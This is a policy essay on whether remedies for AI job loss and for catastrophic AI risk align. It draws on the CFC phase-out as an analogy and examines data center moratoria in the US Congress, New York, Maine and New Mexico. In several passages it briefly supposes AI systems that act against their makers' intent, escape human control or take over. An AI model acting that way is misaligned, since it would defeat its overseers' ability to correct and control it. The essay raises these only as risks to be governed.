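# Do remedies for AI job loss and remedies for catastrophic AI risk point the same way?

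## The two sets of remedies and the CFC comparison

People worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for two different reasons. Many expect it to take jobs from them or their children, and the usual proposed remedies are retraining, income support, limits on automation and a slower rollout. Others fear a catastrophe, such as an attack with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, or a system that its makers can no longer control. They ask for limits on computing power, oversight of the strongest models and pauses in development. The worry about jobs seems to be more common in the United States. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a policy framework from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that about three-quarters of surveyed US adults fear job losses from AI, based on the average of several polls. Some people have both fears. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer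 Anthropic, wrote about the disruption of "most existing jobs" and about attacks by criminals and repressive governments in a single essay in 2026.

A law to protect jobs might also reduce the risk of catastrophe, leave it unchanged, or raise it, and a law to prevent catastrophe might likewise reduce job loss, leave it unchanged, or increase it. If the two sets of remedies point the same way, people who worry about work and people who worry about catastrophe can support the same bills. If the remedies conflict, an alliance between the two groups will probably break up once somebody has to draft a bill.

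Displacement is the loss of paid work because an AI system does the tasks instead. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' intent. Displacement harms particular workers, while a catastrophe would harm everybody. Restricting CFCs was a single environmental measure that dealt with two harms that differed in roughly this way.

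### How ending CFCs reduced two harms at once

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, air conditioners, foam, solvents and aerosol cans. They are also very stable, and this turned out to be the trouble. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so over years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, and it screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. At that height the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and set a chlorine atom free, and the chlorine then goes through a two-step cycle:

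Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported a common 1987 estimate of 20,000 additional skin cancer cases a year in the United States for each 1 percent of ozone lost. Ultraviolet light also harms crops and the small organisms at the bottom of aquatic food chains.

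Ending CFC production addresses all of these harms because the chlorine causes every one of them, so nobody had to choose between protecting their own skin and protecting the world's crops. But people could get the personal benefit only through collective action. Someone who gave up hairspray did nothing measurable for their own cancer risk, and even a large country acting alone could not do much. According to a background paper for Ronald Reagan's cabinet in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), rules in the United States alone would not protect the ozone layer and would put American firms at a disadvantage.

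Governments negotiated a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. It initially required its 45 signatories to cut their CFC use by roughly half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and about a year after the treaty's adoption the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called for a complete phase-out. Bans on making and importing CFCs took effect by 1996, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to close by the 2060s, according to *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed* (Waxman, 2019). The EPA estimates the benefit at about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths avoided among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). There is no doubt that the treaty reduces skin cancer deaths, but the figure is a projection because most of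 those people's lives still lie wholly or partly ahead.

### Hats, sunglasses and lotion

On May 20, 1987, Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, a committee of cabinet members, met to discuss the American negotiating position on the CFC treaty. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, is on the list of participants. The following week the press reported that he had proposed an alternative to curbing CFCs, a government campaign of "personal protection" urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. Environmental groups called for his resignation and named the idea the Ray-Ban Plan.

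Hodel's exact words are uncertain, and the remark is best described as "attributed to Hodel", because every account rests on what people said afterwards about a closed meeting. His spokesman, David Prosperi, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not know how Hodel had phrased the suggestion. Prosperi did not deny that it stressed protection from the sun, but he said that Hodel had "no particular affinity" for such a campaign and only wanted the president to have several options. An unnamed aide added that a policy of regulation alone would force Reagan into a choice at odds with his own philosophy. In TIME's *Don Hodel’s Ray-Ban Plan*, Hodel himself retreats to saying that the plan was one option among several. Among later writers, Waxman says that Hodel "reportedly" made the remark, and *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* describes the report as anecdotal. In another version,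 Hodel never made the remark and a State Department staffer leaked a falsehood.

His department's position is better documented, and the documents make him look less eccentric. TIME reported that Hodel recommended against signing any treaty. But the options memo that the Domestic Policy Council sent to Reagan in June 1987 lists Interior among the supporters of a freeze on CFC production at 1986 levels, which the council expected to deliver most of the health and environmental benefit. Interior objected to the cuts after the freeze. It wanted a 20 percent cut to go ahead only if a majority of the treaty's parties voted for it after a scientific review, and it wanted no schedule yet for a further 30 percent cut. The memo was written after the ridicule, so the department may have softened its position by then. Interior also argued that, in fairness, Europe and Japan should first match the 1978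 American ban on CFC aerosols, which they had never done. Negroponte (1987), a senior State Department official, passed this argument on to the Secretary of State in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*. He replied that Washington had tried that proposal four years earlier and that other countries had rejected it because Americans still used more CFCs per head than Europeans did. Reagan approved both cuts, with each to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it.

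If the government had run the campaign and dropped the treaty, people who followed the advice would have had fewer skin cancers than people who ignored it, but the ozone layer would have kept thinning. "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses," David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told reporters. Even the personal half of the remedy had a larger downside than it seemed. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths in the United States, among people then alive and those born through 2075, and that the benefits exceeded the costs by about 100 to 1. The estimate assumed that people would not change their behavior. The reply to that objection, in talking points for the May 20 meeting held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library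 papers, was that covering up is itself a loss, because people highly value being outdoors without having to think about it.

Doniger also said that people should wear hats in strong sun, and he was right. CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades even with a treaty, and people needed some protection in the meantime. The mistake was to offer protection as an alternative to cutting CFCs. Retraining and income support for people who lose work to AI may likewise be well worth having but no substitute for measures on AI development, because they don't address the source of the problem.

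### The substitute that warmed the climate

Even the CFC phase-out involved some conflict. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners still needed a working fluid, and many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine, so they spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The substitute that made it affordable to solve one global problem was therefore contributing to another.

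This conflict is easy to overstate. CFCs also warm the climate, and the National Security Archive cites a US government estimate that removing them under the treaty prevented 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius of warming by 2100. HFCs offset some of that gain. The treaty's parties did not agree to reduce HFCs gradually until 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, nearly three decades after the treaty. They could do this by amendment because the 1987 negotiators had planned for periodic reviews of the science and allowed chemicals to be added to the list.

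The phase-out also needed support from industry. Major CFC manufacturers endorsed the American effort to get an international agreement in 1987. Without a treaty, Congress or the courts would probably have forced cuts on American firms alone. The chemical company DuPont then developed replacements at a reasonable cost, so it had little reason to defend CFCs. When the United States and European countries agreed to speed up the cuts in March 1989, developing countries, which would have to buy the replacements, opposed the new timetable, citing the price of substitutes, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

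Some people think the ozone case is too easy to teach anything about harder problems. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editors argued this about climate change in 2015. They wrote that changing the refrigerant in home appliances is a small job compared with phasing out fossil fuels, which had no replacement at a comparable price. Lee Thomas, who had run the EPA under Reagan, replied that the cases were not exact parallels, but that the willingness to act on evidence and industry's response once governments acted carried over to climate change. *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* (Physics Today, 2015) covers the dispute.

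The *Journal*'s objection has real force for AI, and another difference between AI and CFCs may matter more. Skin cancer was a side effect of CFCs that refrigerator buyers weren't paying for, so chemists could remove the harm and keep the refrigeration. Job displacement is often much closer to what the AI customer is paying for. An employer who buys an AI system to run a call center with fewer people would not see a system that needed the same number of people as an equivalent substitute. The CFC phase-out therefore shows what a remedy with a double benefit looks like, but it doesn't show that AI has one.

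### From chips to the lost job

Job loss from AI comes at the end of a long chain of events that begins with compute, the chips and processing time that companies use to build or run AI models, most of it in large data centers. Before and between releases, developers use compute for research and for training, the process that builds a model's abilities. Felipecalerof's Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the final training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, at only about 10 percent of the compute used in research and development.

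Deployment, the next stage, means putting the model to use, either externally with customers or internally at the company that made it. Running a finished model is called inference, and developers measure and bill it in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. Some developers also publish a model's files so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and nobody can reliably recall them once copies are in circulation.

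An employer becomes involved only after that. A firm builds the model into its work, finds that fewer people can handle the load, and lays some workers off or leaves the next junior position unfilled. The person without the job then needs something to live on.

| Stage | What happens | A measure that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Companies build up compute | A freeze on new data centers |
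| Research and training | Developers build the model's abilities | A pause or a slower pace for frontier training |
| Release | The developer decides who may use the model | Tests before release |
| Everyday use | Customers run the model and pay by the token | A tax on AI use |
| The employer's decision | A firm hands tasks from people to the model | Legal limits on automating certain work |
| The lost job | A worker is laid off or never hired | Counts of AI layoffs; retraining |
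| Income afterwards | The household looks for other money | Income support; public shares in AI companies |

Catastrophic risk arises well before the end of this chain. A dangerous model can do damage as soon as it exists if a thief copies it or its maker runs it internally with too much access, and soon after release if a customer misuses it. None of this requires employers to have reorganized their offices. According to felipecalerof, misuse and loss of control come mostly from models being more capable, while unemployment depends on how intensively employers use them.

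The two harms share the upstream stages and diverge around deployment, so a sensible first guess is that measures on chips and training affect both, while measures on workplaces and household income affect only job loss. Given what happened with HFCs, I would not rely on that guess too heavily.

Customers' payments for inference help fund the next round of chips, so a measure that targets AI use in workplaces can also affect training after a delay.

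### What each side proposes

Brookings sorts the proposals for workers into four groups. Brakes slow the automation of labor to give people time to adjust. Illinois passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and several states require human judgment when an algorithm helps decide matters such as insurance benefits. Steers change the choices that workers and employers make, for example by drawing young people into nursing and the building trades, or by using government purchasing to favor AI tools that make workers more valuable. Buffers soften the effects of job loss after it happens. They include unemployment insurance and wage insurance, which usually makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. Brookings also counts training as a buffer, reasoning that training does not by itself produce good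 jobs. Shifts change the place of paid work in people's lives, through a shorter working week or a public fund that owns part of the wealth AI creates.

The groups overlap. New York lawmakers have introduced bills to tax or withhold subsidies from companies that replace human workers. Brookings classifies these bills as steers, though a high enough tax would act as a brake. Bill Gates's "robot tax" was meant to slow automation and pay for retraining, which makes it both a brake and a buffer.

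For the comparison with catastrophic risk, it matters more that Brookings's brakes apply to automation and, as Brookings says, need not discourage AI adoption or undermine the technology's development. A state could adopt every brake on the list while developers trained stronger models at full speed. There is still some overlap, because consumer safety was part of the motive for the rules on human judgment, and a person who has to approve a decision might catch a dangerous one.

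Most measures against catastrophe apply earlier, before a model is widely used. Compute governance means tracking, limiting or conditioning access to compute to control AI development. It is attractive because inspectors can count physical things like chips and data centers, unlike ideas for better training methods. A pause halts the training or release of models above some level, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Testing and oversight involve checking what a frontier model can do and how it behaves before many people have access to it.

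felipecalerof offers a detailed version. The author would put a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies spend on research and development, a progressive tax on such compute below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a guard against evasion. For mass unemployment the author proposes a different instrument, a tax on the deployment of the more capable models. The choice between caps and taxes follows from how each harm grows. If harm jumps at some threshold, a cap is the better tool, because it controls the quantity directly. If harm rises smoothly with use, a tax does better, since it lets the most valuable uses continue and prices out the rest. Catastrophe goes in the threshold class on this view, and unemployment in the smooth one.

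The argument works from first principles and uses sketched curves, not measurements, and the author is not sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable. The reasoning about unemployment seems sound. The threshold for catastrophe is hard to locate, and a cap in the wrong place would either do very little or stop a good deal of harmless work. Still, the author set out to handle both harms and ended up with two instruments, which suggests that the harms call for different remedies.

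Any measure that slows development also faces the problem of an overhang, which is progress in chips and methods that builds up during the slowdown and that developers can use immediately when it ends. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size for six months. Meanwhile, chip designers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding cheaper methods. When the ban ends, the same money buys a much bigger jump in ability than it would have bought before. The overhang also causes trouble during the slowdown, because the forbidden level gets cheaper to reach and more companies and countries can afford it.

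### How uncertain both harms are

Nobody knows how large either harm will be. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes three views on jobs. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. The patient expect change to take several decades, because models are unreliable and firms are slow to reorganize. The excited expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Each view has some evidence to support it. In OpenAI's test of realistic office tasks, expert judges rated the answers from the company's GPT-5.4 model as equal to or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. But on a set of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system as of March 2026 produced acceptable work in only 4.17 percent of cases. Both results are more than half a year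 old, which is a long time in this field.

The employment data are also hard to interpret. Stanford researchers found in November 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others. Tawil reports that employment of older workers, and employment in occupations with little exposure to AI, had not changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Other economists dispute how much of any such gap is due to AI, and Brookings sees no consensus so far on the job effects.

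Catastrophic risk is even harder to estimate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. People who take the risk seriously disagree about whether it would involve a takeover by AI systems, a gradual loss of human influence, or a small group gaining too much power. felipecalerof points out that they disagree just as much about what protection would be enough. One can still ask whether a measure would increase or reduce each harm without knowing how large the harm is, but the uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much is worth giving up for that measure.

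### Four questions to ask of a measure

Four questions help to tell whether a given AI measure resembles the CFC phase-out, the hats or the HFCs.

Remedies differ in the stage at which they act. The CFC phase-out cut production at the factory, while hats shielded people's skin from the sun, and most of the difference between the two follows from that. For AI, the stage also limits who can carry out the remedy. A state legislature can regulate employers in its state but has little power over a chip plant abroad.

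A measure's effect on the speed of displacement matters more than its effect on the final total. If an occupation shrinks over thirty years, much of the adjustment can happen through retirement and young people choosing other work. If it shrinks by the same amount in three years, people in mid-career lose their jobs at the same time, in the same towns, and look for the same few openings. A measure that delayed displacement for a year and then let it happen all at once would not slow it in the way that matters to these workers.

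A measure may lower catastrophic risk by limiting how capable models become, or by giving people time to test them and prepare. It may also have no effect on the risk, or raise it, for instance by building up an overhang or by moving development to a place with weaker oversight.

A remedy can also give people an interest in keeping or ending it. DuPont, a large manufacturer, had replacements for CFCs, which gave it a reason to accept the end of CFCs, while the cost of replacements gave poorer countries a reason to resist a faster schedule. AI measures will create such interests too. A licensed profession that the law protects from automation will defend that law for as long as it can, whatever happens to the risk of catastrophe, and a household that receives a yearly payment from AI profits has some reason to want those profits to grow.

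## A freeze on new data centers

Data centers are the first step in the chain that leads to job loss. A company that can't build new ones has less compute to train its next model and run the one it already sells, so a freeze should slow both job loss and the growth of catastrophic risk. On the face of it, a freeze is the AI measure most like ending CFC production.

New York has had a freeze on new data centers since July 2026, New Mexico's incoming governor has promised one for her first day in office, and two members of Congress have drafted a national version. The sponsors of the national bill want to prevent both job loss and human extinction, while state officials mostly worry about electricity and water. These different aims determine what must happen before construction can resume.

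### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, 2026, and Sanders's office published a draft. It opens with about two pages of warnings, mostly from people who run technology companies. They include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and an estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The draft also cites the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

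So a single bill rests on both fears, and its sponsors don't separate them. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), they promise to stop countries from racing each other to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet."

The bill covers any site that meets either of two tests. The first is whether a company uses the site to develop or operate AI models "at scale," a phrase the sponsors leave undefined. The second, based only on hardware, covers a site with a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its components with liquid. Both features are typical of AI hardware, so an inspector could apply this test without knowing what software the site runs. Adjacent sites under common ownership count as one, which stops a company from dividing a large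 campus into small buildings on paper.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers. The ban on upgrades may matter more than the ban on construction. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so a company that replaced old chips with better ones in an existing building would arguably be upgrading it. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading," and a court might read the word more narrowly.

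### What would end the federal freeze

Building could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that "ensure" several outcomes. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity. There would have to be policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence," and AI companies would have to share their wealth with the American people.

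Under the remaining conditions, new data centers could not raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills, harm the environment or take government subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. The sites would also have to create union jobs, with prevailing wages (the going local rate), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, in which builders agree on terms with unions before work begins.

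On paper, the freeze comes close to the CFC pattern because one measure serves both purposes, but its conditions are weaker than they look. The jobs condition has no number attached. It may be impossible to meet if read strictly, because no policy can guarantee that AI never puts anyone out of work, but a retraining program would satisfy a loose reading. The safety condition concerns release, so a developer could train a dangerous model in its existing data centers and use it internally without anyone's approval.

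The freeze also ends only when a new law expressly ends it, which protects it from a company arguing in court that existing laws already meet the conditions. But a later majority in Congress could repeal the freeze with none of the conditions met. The list of conditions is therefore best understood as what the sponsors would hold out for.

The bill would give the Department of Energy subpoena and inspection powers, which supporters of compute governance want some agency to have. The department would have to publish quarterly reports on each site's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and job numbers, among other things. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips at a site or the models a company trains there. Adding those two items would be an easy amendment and would make the bill considerably more useful against catastrophic risk.

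A national moratorium is unlikely to pass soon. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea. Representative Frank Pallone, a prominent Democrat, later announced his support for one at a House Energy and Commerce Committee meeting on July 1, according to UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), a statement from the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, which opposes a moratorium. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump, who champions the industry, can veto what they pass. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again.

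### New York's two freezes

New York has one freeze in force and a stricter one waiting for the governor's signature. The legislature passed the stricter one, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, 2026 (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). For one year, the state's environmental department would issue no permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Existing data centers and projects already under construction could continue, and owners of existing centers could still renew or modify their permits.

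Anna Kelles, an Assembly member whose own moratorium bill went into the package, lists the package's other provisions in a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026). Large data centers would pay for the new power lines and water pipes they need, so that households don't. Builders would pay prevailing wages. Operators would have to get at least 90 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2040. The state would also study the industry's effects on the grid, water, air, farmland, noise and public health.

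Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill and instead issued Executive Order 62 on July 14. The order suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more if their applications were still incomplete that day. It does not affect local permits. News reports, such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), commonly describe the order as a pause of up to one year. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), however, it has no fixed deadline. The freeze lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental review, which Hochul estimates will take a year.

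Hochul had not signed the bill by the start of December. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Technology companies can more or less live with her order but "really, really hate" the legislature's version, the reporter Jon Campbell said in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

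If she signed the bill, it would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and write the rules on wages, renewable power and utility costs into law, but it would not add any condition about AI models. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles explains how the bill improves on the order and lists electronic waste, farmland and public health as its additions to the environmental review.

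### Maine's veto and the November elections

Maine's legislature had earlier passed an 18-month pause on new large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers had not exempted one project. That project was in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). So a state freeze failed over the jobs a data center might bring to that town.

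The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for a freeze in other states. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy. Among the winners of the 34 governor's races that had been called, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts. The new governors of Texas and Ohio, both Democrats who replaced Republicans, have said they would block projects that fail to meet certain standards, which is much weaker than a freeze.

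About three-quarters of voters oppose a new data center in their own community, but only about a quarter called AI data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, which suggests that the opposition is broad but may not be very strong. Some supporters of the freeze worry about that. In KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), Representative Micaela Lara Cadena wonders whether her colleagues' concern will last now that the election is over.

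New Mexico could restrict new data centers in early 2027. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to pause new large projects by executive order until the state adopts "clear and transparent accountability measures." Lara Cadena and three other Democrats want a statutory moratorium, modeled partly on Maine's bill, and have suggested 18 months. A separate bill would make data centers pay their own energy costs, use clean energy, disclose their water use and hire New Mexicans. Its co-author, Representative Kristina Ortez, says writing the detailed rules could take 18 to 24 months. An 18-month moratorium could therefore expire before the rules are finished.

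### What ends a freeze over power and water

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Sites covered | What ends the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Introduced, not passed | AI sites "at scale," or above 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled hardware | A law that ends it, after laws on AI approval, jobs, shared wealth and local effects |
| New York order | In force since July 14 | 50 MW or more | A finished environmental review |
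| New York bill | Awaiting the governor's decision | 20 MW or more | One year passing |
| Maine bill | Vetoed | New large sites | 18 months passing |
| New Mexico plans | A pledge and draft bills | New large sites | State rules for the industry, or possibly 18 months passing |

Only the federal freeze depends on AI's effects on work or safety. The states' concerns about power and water are reasonable. According to Daly, a typical AI-focused data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid. But a freeze justified by power and water use can end without any safety condition being met.

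Suppose New York finishes its review in the summer of 2027 and concludes that new data centers must pay for their own grid connections and recycle their cooling water. A developer could then agree, get its permit and build without any official asking what the models in the building will be able to do, or how many people's work they will take over. The industry is already preparing to meet such demands. By March, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised Trump that they would build or buy new power generation for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades. Two days after the November election, OpenAI published further commitments to communities that host data centers.

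Hochul's exemptions also suggest that her order is aimed at protecting the grid rather than reducing catastrophic AI risk. The order does not apply to sites used mainly for research, including the state's own AI computing consortium, Empire AI, and biomedical research facilities, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. This is sensible as grid policy, but someone who feared AI-designed pathogens would be unlikely to start by exempting biomedical computing.

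The states are trying to solve the problem that their residents complain about. As the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey put it in Scientific American, some data centers are necessary, and the question is where to put them and how to limit the burden on their neighbors. Once a state has answered that question, the industry has clear rules and less local opposition, and may well find building easier than before the freeze. People who support these freezes because they fear AI itself are relying on local complaints about water and power, and they lose that argument once the state has resolved those complaints.

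### How much a freeze would slow AI

Suppose that the country's data centers have 100 units of capacity and would have 150 in two years, and that better chips and software double the work each unit does over the same period. Without a freeze, AI output would triple from 100 to 300. With a freeze, capacity would stay at 100, but output would still double to 200.

If growth is steady, the industry's output reaches 200 after about 15 months without a freeze and after 24 months with one, so a two-year freeze delays that level by about nine months. The gap widens the longer the freeze lasts. After four years on the same trends, output would be 900 without the freeze and 400 with it.

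The doubling depends on what the law lets companies do inside existing buildings. New York's order and bill let operators put new chips into existing data centers if this doesn't require a new permit. A strict reading of "upgrading" in the federal bill would forbid that, leaving only software improvements. If software alone raised the work per unit by 40 percent, output would reach 140 in two years instead of 200. The federal bill would therefore slow AI development much more than its title suggests, and a state freeze would slow it less than the federal bill.

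The delay helps workers only if a shortage of compute is holding employers back. If AI services are scarce, a freeze raises their price, and a firm that would save only a little by automating a task may leave it with a person. But if the main obstacle is that firms take years to reorganize, as those who expect slow change believe, existing data centers may already have enough capacity for most of the displacement to come, and a freeze would change little. When the freeze ends, companies could fill new buildings all at once with the better chips that accumulated in the meantime, which is another form of the overhang problem.

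### Training and ordinary use

The same data centers train new models and run old ones, so critics can object that a freeze restricts a doctor's dictation software as much as a developer's riskiest experiment. The bill's sponsors would presumably accept this, since their definition includes "development or operation." The objection is also weak for someone worried about jobs, because displacement comes from ordinary use, and a measure limited to training would miss most of it for years.

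The problem is serious for catastrophic risk because companies would decide how to divide their capacity. Suppose that in the example, 40 of the original 100 units go to research and training and 60 go to customers. If those shares stay the same and there is no freeze, research and training get 120 of the 300 units of output after two years, and customers get 180. Under the freeze, companies have only 200 units to divide.

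A developer afraid of falling behind its rivals could keep research at the full 120, leaving customers with 80, only a third more than they had at the start. Job displacement would slow a great deal, but dangerous capabilities would arrive as soon as they would have without the freeze. A developer short of money could instead keep customers at 180, leaving research with 20, half of what it began with. The freeze would then slow dangerous capabilities but not displacement. Neither extreme would probably last, because customers' payments fund research and better models attract customers. But the freeze reduces both harms only if companies keep the split between research and customers roughly as it was, and the bill doesn't require that.

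Higher prices may also remove the wrong uses first. An employer who expects to save a salary can pay far more for AI than a student who wants help with algebra or a small clinic that wants its notes typed, so when capacity is short, the student and the clinic are likely to drop out first. This weakens the case for a freeze as a way to protect jobs and favors measures that distinguish between uses.

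The best reply is that a freeze on construction is easier to enforce than a limit on training runs. Inspectors can see a large building site from the road and from the air, and it needs a power connection that a utility has to approve. A training run inside an existing building is much harder to detect. A blunt measure that the government can enforce may reduce risk more than a precise one that it can't, but only if developers don't build elsewhere instead.

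### Where the building would go

Developers can easily move data center projects between states. A model that runs in Ohio can do the work of a claims clerk in Albany, so if a developer builds in Ohio instead, New York's freeze doesn't protect the clerk's job. It doesn't reduce catastrophic risk either. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote after the election that new state rules could divide the country into areas that are open to data centers and areas that are not, the Associated Press reported. As long as enough open areas remain, a state freeze mainly changes where data centers are built. It protects the state's own grid and rivers, which is what most of its supporters asked for.

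Size limits create a similar loophole. A developer in New York can currently avoid Hochul's freeze by planning a 49-megawatt site. Thresholds in other states' moratorium bills range from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026).

Under a national freeze, companies could not avoid the ban by building in another state, so they would look abroad. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. The bill's sponsors respond with an export clause. As soon as the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for use in AI data centers, or otherwise for training or deploying AI at scale. The ban would apply to every country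 without laws comparable to those that would lift the American freeze.

This provision is far more drastic than it sounds, because hardly any country has laws that require approval of AI products, prevent displacement and share the wealth of AI companies. The United States would not have them either when the ban began, so American companies could not install new AI hardware at home or sell it to most of the world. For a time, American chip designers would have almost no lawful buyers for their main product. That would answer the relocation objection better than most critics acknowledge. With so few buyers, chip designers would also invest less in the next generation of chips, so a smaller overhang would build up.

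The export ban would not fully answer the objection. Foreign data centers would keep the chips they already have, and nothing in the text stops American developers from renting time on them. Chinese manufacturers could sell to anyone the ban cut off. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American firms design, so the Commerce Department would have to apply the ban to shipments that never enter the United States. If these gaps were widely used, a larger share of frontier development would take place beyond the reach of American inspectors, and catastrophic risk could rise. Job loss would hardly change, because employers could buy AI services from abroad over the internet.

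The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of a slowdown, but both men said they would support one if other countries slowed down too. The bill's freeze would begin at once, whatever other countries did, and its export ban is meant to press them to follow. The ban might work on governments that depend on American chips, but it is least likely to work on China, the country Burgum and Fetterman had in mind.

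### Why unions disagree

Organized labor is split over the freeze, although it is the group that would most be expected to favor a measure against job loss. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Association of Flight Attendants support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. The AAUP describes nurses and educators as frontline workers who already see early disruption from AI.

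Unions whose members build data centers oppose a freeze. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium, according to a labor reporter in a broadcast published by WLRN (2026). The union objects that bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs" and cost communities tax revenue, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union agrees. North America's Building Trades Unions backed a 1.4-gigawatt data center for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan, and its president attended the groundbreaking in June. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, says that AI needs guardrails but that a moratorium is the wrong way to get them.

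Both sides are probably right about how a freeze would affect their own members. Electricians work at the first stage of the chain, where AI creates jobs, while professors face the later stages, where it may remove them. A freeze would hurt electricians within weeks, as half-built sites shut down. It would delay the harm to professors, but the length of the delay and the size of the harm are uncertain. This is probably why the trades have fought harder.

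Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, replied that short-term construction work doesn't make up for losing many long-term jobs. He has a point about any single site, since most of the builders leave when it is finished. But an electrician can move from site to site for as long as the boom lasts, which may seem like a career to the electrician. How the number of construction jobs compares with the number of long-term jobs lost is an open question. The bill would at least provide some evidence about the construction jobs, because the quarterly reports would have to count temporary and permanent jobs at each data center.

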